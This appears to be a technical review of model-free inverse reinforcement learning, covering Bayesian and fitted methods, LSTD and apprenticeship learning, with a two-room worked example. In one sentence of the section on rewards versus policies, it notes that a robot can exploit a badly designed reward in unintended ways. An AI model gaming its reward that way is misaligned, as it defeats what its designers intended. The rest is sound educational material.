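# Model-free inverse reinforcement learning: Fitted and Bayesian methods and what they need from observed state-action pairs

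## Inferring a reward from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. A reward function represents what an agent is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each action in each situation. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Researchers call the observed agent the expert, whether it is a driver, a pilot, an animal or another program. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions the expert took in them.

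Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for it. Two of them require the expert's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of demonstrations, which is more realistic. By then, economists had worked for over a decade on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, which aims to recover people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended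 routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Markov decision processes

Most IRL methods describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics P(s'|s, a), a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics, also called the transition model, give the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

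The running example is a very small MDP with two states, rooms A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go". "Go" takes the agent to the other room and "stay" leaves it where it is. Both actions always succeed, so P(B|A, go) = 1 and P(A|A, stay) = 1. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward is unspecified because it is what an observer would want to infer.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected return of a policy is the average, over everything that chance may bring, of the discounted sum

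r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2, and a reward three steps away is weighted by one eighth. With a discount factor close to 1, the agent weights rewards in the distant future nearly as much as immediate ones.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of policy π from state s onwards. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π after that. The Bellman equation ties them together:

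Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) V^π(s'), where V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q^π(s, a).

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In the two-room world, for example, Q^π(A, go) = r(A, go) + 0.5 V^π(B).

An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Its Q-function, Q⋆, satisfies a version of the equation with a maximum in place of the average over actions:

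Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) max_a' Q⋆(s', a').

Because γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. Substituting any two guesses for Q⋆ into the right-hand side gives results that are at most γ times as far apart as the guesses, so repeated substitution converges to the solution. This can still take a lot of computation, because each round requires a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. And, as Rawat and Rust stress, a method that tests candidate rewards one after another has to solve the whole problem again for each one.

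### The inverse problem

The forward problem is to find a policy given a reward, the dynamics and a discount factor. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains the expert's behaviour, given an MDP without its reward and either the expert's policy or a set of demonstrations. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, and methods differ in how they choose the one that explains it best.

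The methods also differ in the data they require. A demonstration can be split into state-action pairs (s, a), each consisting of a state and the action the expert took there. If the record also includes the next state, it gives transitions (s, a, s'). Neither pairs nor transitions include the reward. Classical methods need the dynamics as well as the demonstrations, but in many applications the dynamics are unknown.

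### A reward or a copy of the policy

Demonstrations are attractive because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into dense motorway traffic. A designer might award +1 for every action that brings the speeds of the merging car and the nearest car in the lane closer together, and −1 for every action that drives them apart. A car that maximises this score will match speeds but may not keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, because the score doesn't include distance. Fixing each such omission requires another term and more tuning, while recordings of drivers who merge safely already exist. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for robots in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, and add that a robot can exploit a badly designed reward in ways nobody intended.

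Behavioural cloning is a more direct way to learn from demonstrations than IRL. It treats imitation as supervised learning, fitting a policy that predicts the expert's actions from the recorded states. A common choice is the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over all recorded pairs. When there are only a few states, this amounts to counting how often the expert took each action in each state. Cloning needs neither a reward nor the dynamics, and it does not assume that the expert is good at the task. Its best-known weakness is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the data and the states the learner meets. Small errors can lead a cloned policy into states the expert never entered, where it has no expert actions to learn from.

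According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell wanted to infer the reward itself partly because reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and such a model needs a reward. They also wanted it because an artificial agent could use the reward to learn the task, and a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy.

Another reason to infer a reward has since become central, which is that a reward may carry over to new conditions. A policy specifies what to do under the dynamics in which the expert acted. If the dynamics change, the right actions may change too, even though the goal is the same. Suppose someone rewires the two rooms so that "stay" moves the agent and "go" leaves it in place. An agent that copied the rule "go from A, stay in B" would now get stuck in A. A reward for being in B would still lead to the right behaviour,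 provided the observer had inferred that reward and not another that fitted the record equally well. Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely varied the tax much, so past behaviour alone is little guide to the effects of a large cut. Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and used them to predict the effects of alternative tax rates.

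*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which a cloned policy behaves more or less meaninglessly when moved directly to a new environment. Transferring an inferred reward instead can work, but only under some conditions. Arora and Doshi write that a change in the noise of the dynamics does not affect how well a reward transfers. That is plausible for the expert's true reward, but an inferred reward can fail to transfer after such a change.

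*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compares inferred rewards with behavioural cloning on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, giving each method 100 demonstrations. The researchers then tested the results on 1,000 sets of dynamics not used in training and measured the worst shortfall from the best achievable return. A reward inferred under a single set of dynamics did slightly worse than cloning, with a shortfall of 18.18 against 15.05 (both multiplied by 100). Inferring rewards from demonstrations spread over ten sets of dynamics reduced the shortfall to about 3.

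Much of that gain seems to come from the variety of the demonstrations. RIME, an imitation method that also drew on several dynamics but inferred no reward, reached 4.91. In a second set-up, where some of the ten dynamics were similar and others were distinct, the best reward-based method scored 12.63 and cloning 20.01, while taking the ten dynamics in turn gave 19.59, hardly better than cloning. A cloned policy is ready to run, but a reward is of no use in a new setting until someone has found a good policy for it there, and these scores don't include that extra work.

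### Two models of the expert

Inferring rewards from actions requires an assumption about how the expert chooses actions given a reward. The simplest assumption is that the expert is optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q⋆. Each recorded pair (s, a) then implies that Q⋆(s, a) ≥ Q⋆(s, b) for every other action b. A candidate reward is acceptable if its Q⋆ satisfies these inequalities for all recorded pairs.

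People in the same recorded situation make different choices, but an optimal expert can do so only if the actions have exactly equal value. If a method assumes the expert is optimal, one mistake in a long demonstration is enough to rule out the true reward.

The usual alternative is the Boltzmann, or softmax, expert, who takes better actions more often but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

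The number β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, the expert picks the better one with probability 0.5 at β = 0, about 0.73 at β = 1 and about 0.99 at β = 5. As β approaches infinity, the expert's behaviour approaches exact optimality. In the economics literature, β usually stands for the discount factor, and a scale parameter σ corresponds to 1/β.

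The formula leaves open which Q-function goes into it. One option is the ordinary Q⋆, which describes an expert who values each action as if all later choices would be perfect and then sometimes slips. Much recent work takes another option, in which the expert's values already allow for the way the expert will choose later on. With β = 1, the value of a state is then the soft value

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

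and the Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) log Σ_a' exp Q(s', a').

With β fixed at 1, the choice rule becomes π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). This loses no generality here, because multiplying every reward by β has the same effect on behaviour as changing β.

The name "soft" refers to the maximum. For Q-values of 1 and 0, the soft value is about 1.31, while the ordinary maximum is 1. In general, the soft value lies between the maximum and the maximum plus the logarithm of the number of actions. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the soft Bellman equation, like the ordinary one, has exactly one solution. The log-sum never changes by more than the largest change among its Q-values, so each substitution multiplies the gap between two guesses by at most γ. In the two-room world, each substitution at least halves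 the gap.

Two accounts of the expert lead to the formula log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) for the value of a state, which is higher than the Q-value of the best action in it. In the first, economists assume that every action carries a small extra payoff that the expert sees and the observer does not. These payoffs average zero and vary at random from one occasion to the next, following a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The expert takes the action with the highest total of Q-value and extra payoff. To the observer, the choices then look random, with softmax probabilities, and the average of the highest total is log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). This average exceeds the best Q-value because the expert can switch to another action whenever its extra payoff makes its total higher.

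Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the expert earns a bonus for being unpredictable. At each step the bonus equals the entropy of the policy, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The expert therefore chooses probabilities that maximise Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) plus the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) minus a constant, which is the softmax rule again. The constant is the soft value, which is also the maximum value of the expert's objective.

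Kang shows that, with matching scales, the two accounts produce the same Q-function, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded transitions, so no amount of this kind of data could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find the economists' account of people more plausible, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own choices. The choice between the accounts makes no difference to inferring a reward, as long as the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation hold.

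### The experts in the two-room world

The two-room world has two experts. The optimal expert always goes from A and always stays in B. The noisy expert, a Boltzmann expert with β = 1, goes from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.9.

| State | Action | Probability, optimal expert | Probability, noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | 1 | 0.8 |
| A | stay | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0.9 |
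| B | go | 0 | 0.1 |

Starting in A, the optimal expert produces the demonstration (A, go), then (B, stay) repeated until the recording ends. The noisy expert might produce (A, stay), (A, go), (B, stay), (B, stay), (B, go), (A, go). Written as transitions, the first two of these pairs are (A, stay, A) and (A, go, B).

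## What "model-free" means in inverse reinforcement learning

To score a candidate reward, most methods must work out the return each action leads to, which depends on the next state. An observer can write down the dynamics of the two-room world in four lines, but nobody can do that for motorway traffic or a patient's response to a drug. A model-free method is not given the dynamics and does not explicitly estimate them, although it may use the next states in the record.

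The term "model-free" comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. As Rawat and Rust explain, a model-free algorithm uses raw transitions (s, a, s') directly, while a model-based one constructs or estimates P(s'|s, a) and plans with it. Usage in IRL is looser. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) counts a method as model-free if it needs no prior knowledge of the dynamics, so a method that starts without this knowledge and then estimates the dynamics would still qualify. In *Density Matching Reward Learning*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) classify one such method as model-free. That method, from Herman and colleagues' *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), fits a reward and a transition model together. Under the reinforcement learning definition it is model-based, because it estimates a transition model.

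### Levels of access to the environment

Because the label "model-free" alone doesn't specify what a method needs to run, this section compares methods by the access to the environment they require, starting with the most demanding case.

Some methods, such as maximum causal entropy IRL, need the dynamics themselves. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this as the most popular formulation of IRL. In each round, the method uses P(s'|s, a) to solve the soft Bellman equation for the current reward and to compute how often the resulting policy would visit each state and action. It then adjusts the reward to bring those visits closer to the expert's.

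Other methods replace the computations with trials in a simulator or a live environment. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from those the learner generates by running its policy. It also trains the policy to generate pairs that the classifier classifies as the expert's. Whoever wrote the simulator had to know the dynamics, but the algorithm only draws next states from the simulator, one at a time. Gleave and Toyer call two relatives of this method, guided cost learning and adversarial IRL, "dynamics-free approximations".

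A fixed batch of extra transitions, collected beforehand under another policy, can replace live trials. Boularias, Kober and Peters used this idea in 2011 to develop relative entropy IRL. Their method takes trajectories from a baseline policy, which may act at random, and gives more weight to those with a high candidate reward. The weighted averages estimate what a policy suited to that reward would collect.

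Some methods have still less access, with only the expert's transitions to learn from. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) estimate Q-values for a candidate reward by regression on these transitions, then compute the probability of the expert's actions under those Q-values.

The least demanding methods use state-action pairs without next states. A demonstration in its original order still contains next states, because each pair's next state is the state in the following pair. They are unavailable to a method only if the pairs are shuffled or come from isolated moments, or if the method ignores their order. Behavioural cloning can learn a policy without next states, but inferring a reward without them is harder.

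Choi and colleagues estimate the density μ̂(s, a) of the expert's state-action pairs and choose the reward that maximises Σ μ̂(s, a) r(s, a), with the length of the reward vector limited to 1. In a small table, this reward is the vector of pair frequencies rescaled to length 1. The noisy expert's six recorded pairs in the two-room world are "go" from A twice, "stay" in B twice and each of the other two pairs once. The method would give rewards of about 0.63 to the frequent pairs and 0.32 to the rare ones. Going from A would then have the same reward as staying in B, even if the expert left A only to reach B. The full method smooths the density over similar pairs and gives later steps more weight, but it doesn't use next states to distinguish a goal from the steps towards it.

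| What the method may use | Example | Model-free? | Can run on the expert's records alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Maximum causal entropy IRL | No | No |
| A simulator or live environment | GAIL | Yes | No |
| A fixed batch of extra transitions | Relative entropy IRL | Yes | No |
| The expert's transitions alone | Reward-prior method of Tossou and Dimitrakakis | Yes | Yes |
| State-action pairs without next states | Density matching reward learning | Yes | Yes |

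The same approach can have model-based and model-free versions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes inverse action-value iteration, which computes a reward in closed form from known dynamics, and inverse Q-learning, its model-free extension. Structured classification IRL (SCIRL) learns a reward by classifying the expert's actions. Choi and colleagues list it as model-free, while Tossou and Dimitrakakis write that it uses the real environment model. The disagreement concerns one of its inputs, the discounted sums of reward features that the expert collects on average, which a user can calculate from known dynamics or estimate from the demonstrations.

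A paper can also leave unclear in what sense its method is model-free. In *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Jain, Doshi and Banerjee (2019) stress that their method, unlike relative entropy IRL, doesn't need a second set of trajectories from a non-expert. They replace the Bellman equation with a form of Q-learning that takes the next state from a trajectory. But their algorithm updates Q for every state and action "using Boltzmann exploration", which means the learner tries actions with softmax probabilities. If the learner does explore this way, it needs an environment to supply the next states for actions the expert never took.

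### Strictly batch learning

*Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* (2020) uses "strictly batch" for the setting where only records exist. The learner sees no rewards, doesn't know the dynamics and cannot interact further with the environment. Medicine is the standard example. A hospital may have thousands of records of doctors' decisions, but to run GAIL it would have to treat patients according to half-trained policies to give the classifier something to compare with those decisions. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2020) also rules out relative entropy IRL, because a hospital cannot let an arbitrary policy treat patients to produce a baseline.

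The difficulty arises even in the two-room world, where the optimal expert's record contains only going from A and staying in B. Suppose that, partway through training, the learner's policy is to stay in A. If the algorithm has access to the environment, one trial shows that the agent remains in A, and training can continue. The record has no transition for staying in A, so the algorithm can't use it to determine where this policy leads. GAIL is model-free because it doesn't need to know P(s'|s, a), but it still needs fresh samples from P(s'|s, a) every time the policy changes.

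Some adversarial methods need fewer new transitions because they reuse earlier ones from a replay buffer, a store of the learner's past trials. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning* points out that these methods still operate online, because the learner keeps adding to the buffer.

The same paper compares seven families of imitation methods, from maximum margin to adversarial ones. None can run in a strictly batch setting in its original form, but each has an offline adaptation. Adapting classical IRL requires estimating a new policy's return from records of an old one each time the reward is updated. These estimates are hard to make well, and errors in them affect the reward. The paper's own method doesn't infer a reward. It learns a policy and a model of which states the expert visits, using state-action pairs alone. This may suit someone who only wants to imitate the expert under the same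 dynamics.

### Fitting Q and fitting a model

A method that works from recorded data can learn about the dynamics only from the recorded next states, which raises the question of whether it is really model-free. In the simplest case, this question can be answered exactly.

Suppose the door between the two rooms sometimes sticks, so "go" can fail. The record contains four attempts to go from A; three ended in B and one in A. The candidate reward is 1 for any action in B and 0 for any action in A, and γ is 0.5 as before. The current guesses for the rooms' values are V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2.

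Fitted Q-iteration, which Ernst and colleagues introduced in 2005, turns every recorded transition into a training example for a regression. The input is the pair (s, a), and the target is r(s, a) + γV(s'), where V comes from the previous round. In ordinary reinforcement learning, r is the recorded reward, whereas in IRL it is the candidate reward. The three successful attempts each have a target of 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the failed attempt has 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If each pair has its own entry in a table, the entry that minimises the squared error is the mean of its targets, so Q(A, go) = 0.875.

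A model-based method would start by counting. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) defines the empirical MDP as the one with transition probabilities

P̂(s'|s, a) = count(s, a, s') / N,

where N is the number of times the pair (s, a) occurs in the data. For going from A, this gives a probability of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A. The Bellman equation then yields 0 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.875, the same number.

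The agreement holds for any reward and any guess at the values, because averaging targets over records is the same as weighting next states by their frequencies. Starting from the same guess, both procedures produce the same Q-values in every round and converge to the same solution, if the data contain every state-action pair the calculation needs. The argument holds however V(s') is computed from the Q-values, so it covers both the soft value and the ordinary maximum. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version, in which the table groups similar states and the model describes transitions between the groups.

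The two procedures also make the same mistakes. Planning with P̂ as if it were exactly right is called certainty equivalence, and *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) notes that it is inaccurate when the frequencies in the batch differ from the true probabilities. If the door really opens nine times in ten, the correct value of Q(A, go), given the same guesses, is 0.95, and fitted Q-iteration and the empirical model have the same error.

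### The equivalence with linear features

Tables are impractical when there are many states, so methods often write Q as a weighted sum of features, Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)·w. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that an equivalence survives for evaluating a given policy. Fitting Q by repeated regression gives the same estimate as inserting a certain p̂ into the Bellman equation. For a pair (s, a), this p̂ gives the next state in the n-th record a weight of

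cₙ(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Σ̂ is the sum of φ(sₙ, aₙ)φ(sₙ, aₙ)ᵀ over the records, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix for stability. If every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 otherwise, and the stabilising term is zero, then cₙ is 1/N for records of the same pair and 0 for all others. These are the observed frequencies again.

With other features, the weights need not be probabilities. Suppose there are two features, the constant 1 and a number x, such as the speed of a car. The data contain one transition at x = 0 and one at x = 1, and the method needs a prediction at x = 2. A straight line through the two known points gives a weight of 2 to the next state recorded at x = 1 and −1 to the one recorded at x = 0. Because a transition probability cannot be negative, Duan and Wang remark that p̂ is not necessarily a genuine transition model. It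 gives exactly the fitted answer in the Bellman equation, but it could not be used to simulate the car.

Least-squares temporal differences (LSTD) is a method that skips the repeated regressions and solves for their end point directly. Write φₙ for the features of the n-th recorded pair, rₙ for its reward and φ'ₙ for the features that follow, averaged over the actions of the policy. LSTD finds the w that satisfies

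Σₙ φₙ(φₙ − γφ'ₙ)ᵀ w = Σₙ φₙ rₙ.

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σₙ φₙφₙᵀ, where it exists, gives w = R̂ + γM̂w. The vector R̂ holds the coefficients from regressing rewards on features, and the matrix M̂ holds those from regressing the next features on the current ones. M̂ is a small linear model of the dynamics that predicts average features instead of states. *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) therefore presents LSTD as a plug-in solution, which replaces unknown quantities with estimates from the data. For a task with a fixed number of steps, *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) writes the fitted value as a sum of terms in which M̂ acts on R̂ once for each step ahead, as a planner would roll a model forward.

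Tossou and Dimitrakakis write that they "avoid explicitly estimating a model altogether". They apply LSTD to the expert's transitions to obtain a matrix C, which converts the weights of any candidate reward into the weights of a Q-function. The algorithm computes C once and reuses it for every candidate. It never forms P̂, so it is model-free under the definition above. Even so, C contains everything the method has learned about the dynamics, and it is used where earlier methods needed P(s'|s, a).

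### What is left of the distinction

"Explicit" in the definition therefore refers to how an algorithm computes its answer, and in these cases two different computations give the same answer. This explains a difference in vocabulary that Rawat and Rust report. Economists often call methods that use historical data "model-based", because anyone with the transitions could estimate the dynamics from them.

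One remaining difference is how much the computer has to store. An MDP with 1,000 states and 5 actions has 5,000 Q-values but 5 million transition probabilities. When only recorded transitions are available, the saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because an algorithm that refits Q for each candidate reward has to keep the records, and a table of observed counts has at most one non-zero entry per record.

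How errors spread to unfamiliar states matters more. The equivalence covers tables, grouped states and linear features, but it doesn't generally extend to neural networks. A network that predicts Q and one that predicts next states will usually make different errors where the data are thin. Chen and Jiang show that the two approaches also need different guarantees. A model-based learner can succeed with a manageable amount of data if the true dynamics are among its candidates and the data cover the environment well enough. The standard guarantee for fitted Q-iteration requires that the true Q-function be among the candidates and that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate give another candidate. Adding functions to the set can break the second condition. Chen and Jiang conjectured that the first condition alone is not enough for value-based methods, and Foster and colleagues proved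 this in 2021. The second condition is harder to meet in IRL because the Bellman equation changes with every candidate reward.

A model's assumptions may be wrong. According to Rawat and Rust, Adusumilli and Eckardt estimate rewards with LSTD and find it less precise than full maximum likelihood when the researcher knows the mathematical form of the dynamics. As that form becomes richer and there is more to estimate, the gap shrinks and LSTD eventually becomes more precise.

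An explicit model has a clear advantage in planning. If someone changes the two rooms so that "stay" moves the agent, an observer with a table of P̂ can swap the relevant entries and solve the MDP again. The observer can't make that change in a fitted Q-function, because each value combines the reward with the old dynamics. The matrix C is more flexible because it accepts any reward, but it describes what follows when the expert continues to act as before. Rawat and Rust conclude that predicting behaviour under changed dynamics still requires a model. They add that model-free IRL makes an easily overlooked assumption that the expert's beliefs about the dynamics were correct, since it uses the recorded next states in place of what the expert anticipated.

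### Fitted IRL, FIRL, f-IRL and Bayesian IRL

"Fitted IRL" is a convenient label for methods that obtain a reward by classification or regression on a fixed set of recorded transitions, by analogy with fitted Q-iteration. It is not an established name for one algorithm. *The QLBS Q-Learner Goes NuQLear* (2018), a paper on pricing financial options, uses both fitted Q-iteration and IRL but does not call any method "Fitted IRL". It treats IRL as the same batch problem as reinforcement learning, with the rewards missing from the data. Its reward formula is known except for one number, the trader's risk aversion, so its inverse problem is much narrower than usual.

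The names FIRL and BNP-FIRL are confusingly similar. Levine, Popović and Koltun introduced FIRL in 2010 as a method for constructing reward features. It starts from simple components, such as "in the left lane" and "close to another car", and joins them with logical operations into features that help to explain the demonstrations. Tossou and Dimitrakakis note that it uses the true model of the environment, so it is not model-free. The survey by Arora and Doshi includes BNP-FIRL, a later, related Bayesian method in whose name the F also refers to features.

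The f in f-IRL, by contrast, stands for f-divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) looks for a reward that leads an agent to visit states as often as the expert does. Each round trains a policy on the current reward, runs it to collect new trajectories, and raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the agent. The method needs only a record of the expert's states, without actions, but it also needs an environment throughout, so it is model-free but cannot run strictly batch. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) adds that it applies only to rewards that depend on the state alone, which excludes any penalty for an action.

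Bayesian IRL combines a prior over rewards with the likelihood of the observed actions to infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Whether a Bayesian method is model-free depends on how it obtains the Q-values in the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir's original 2007 method computes them from known dynamics, so it is not model-free. Tossou and Dimitrakakis estimate them from the expert's transitions, which makes their variant model-free, though only loosely Bayesian. They search for the single most probable reward, and because their experiments use a flat prior, this is the reward under which the recorded actions are most likely.

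## Matching the expert's expected return

An observer who only wants a good policy can look for one that would earn about as much as the expert under the expert's true reward, without identifying that reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to find such a policy when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. "Apprenticeship learning" means learning a task from an expert's demonstrations.

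### Return as a weighted sum

Suppose that r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). For a car, the features φ might indicate which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. The observer knows the features but not the weights w. Because the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the discounted sum:

E[Σ_t γᵗ w·φ(s_t, a_t)] = w·E[Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t, a_t)] = w·μ(π).

The feature expectations of a policy π are the vector μ(π) of discounted feature sums that π collects on average. They depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward.

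Let μ_E stand for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that those of the learner's policy lie within a distance ε of them. If w has length at most 1, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the learner's return is within ε of the expert's for every such w, including the expert's own. The limit on the length of w only fixes a scale, since multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies any difference in returns by 1,000. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is only roughly a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error.

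In the two-room world, suppose one feature indicates being in A and the other indicates being in B. The feature expectations are discounted counts of the steps spent in each room, and with γ = 0.5 they always add up to 2. Starting from A, the optimal expert spends one step there and the rest in B, so the counts are 1 for A and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 for B. A policy that always goes alternates between the rooms, so its counts are 1 + 0.25 + … = 1.33 for A and 0.67 for B. The distance between (1, 1) and (1.33, 0.67) is 0.47, so the two policies' returns can differ by at most 0.47 under any reward with weights of length 1 or less. Weights of −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B produce this maximum difference.

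### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng turn the bound into a search for a policy whose feature expectations are close to μ_E. Their simpler version, the projection method, keeps a running point μ̄ and moves it towards μ_E:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and set μ̄ equal to them.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. Stop if the length of w is at most ε.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s, a), and compute its feature expectations μ.
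4. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ, then return to step 2.

The update in step 4 is

μ̄ ← μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄)] (μ − μ̄).

Step 2 uses this w because, among all weight vectors of the same length, it gives the expert the largest advantage over the learner. Step 3 then finds a policy that does well where the learner falls short. μ̄ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations found so far. A learner can achieve μ̄ by drawing one of the policies at random at the start, with those weights as probabilities, and following it throughout.

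The noisy expert in the two-room world has room counts of (1.16, 0.84). If the algorithm starts with the policy that always goes, which has counts of (1.33, 0.67), then w is (−0.18, 0.18), with a length of 0.25. The best policy for this reward goes from A and stays in B, and its counts are (1, 1). The line between the two policies' counts passes through the expert's, so the algorithm stops after one round. It outputs a mixture that uses the first policy with probability 0.47 and the second otherwise. The mixture's room counts match the expert's, although neither policy behaves like the expert.

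With k features that range from 0 to 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). They also show that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. Neither number depends on how many states there are. The second is very cautious: in the two-room world, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 7,000 demonstrations, though a single one from the optimal expert, if it is long enough, reveals everything about that expert's room counts.

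Their other version, the max-margin method, picks the w of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin. Gammelli and colleagues present this version in their 2026 textbook. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets this reward as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far, which makes the later adversarial methods look less new.

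Abbeel and Ng tested both versions on a 128 by 128 grid, where they converged at similar speeds. With only a few demonstrations, the learner came close to the expert's return, while three methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more. The comparison somewhat favors IRL because its planning step used the exact dynamics, which the copying methods did not use.

In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" to "nasty" (hitting as many cars as possible). The learned policies recognisably reproduced each style. The nice driver and the learned policy both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent there. The weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and positive for the nasty one, but Abbeel and Ng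 stress that their theory guarantees only the return, not the weights.

### How much has to match

Equal return under a single reward is a very weak requirement. If the reward is the same in both rooms, the optimal expert and the policy that always goes earn the same return, even though they behave quite differently. Under a reward of zero, every policy earns the same return. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this as the trivial case of a reward that explains any demonstration. An algorithm that chose one reward and then matched the expert's return under it could learn a useless policy.

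Abbeel and Ng's bound needs equal returns under every reward in a class, namely all weighted sums of the chosen features. This holds only when the feature expectations are equal. How much of the expert's behaviour it captures depends on the features, as the discounted number of "go" actions shows:

| Policy, starting in A | Count for A | Count for B | Count of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
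| Always go | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Noisy expert | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Mixture found by the projection algorithm | 1.16 | 0.84 | 1.47 |

The mixture matches the noisy expert's expected return under every reward that depends only on the room. If each move also incurs a penalty of 1, which the room features cannot represent, the mixture's expected return falls by 1.47 and the expert's by 1.01.

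The strictest version gives every state-action pair its own feature. Feature expectations then become discounted state-action frequencies, also called occupancies. Kang defines them as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes them add up to 1. The return is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) divided by 1 − γ, so two policies with the same frequencies have the same return under any reward at all. The frequencies also determine the policy in every state it visits, since π(a|s) is d(s, a) divided by the total for that state. An exact match therefore amounts to copying the expert. The difference from behavioural cloning appears when the match is only approximate: cloning penalises wrong actions in the expert's states, while frequency matching also penalises the learner for drifting into other states.

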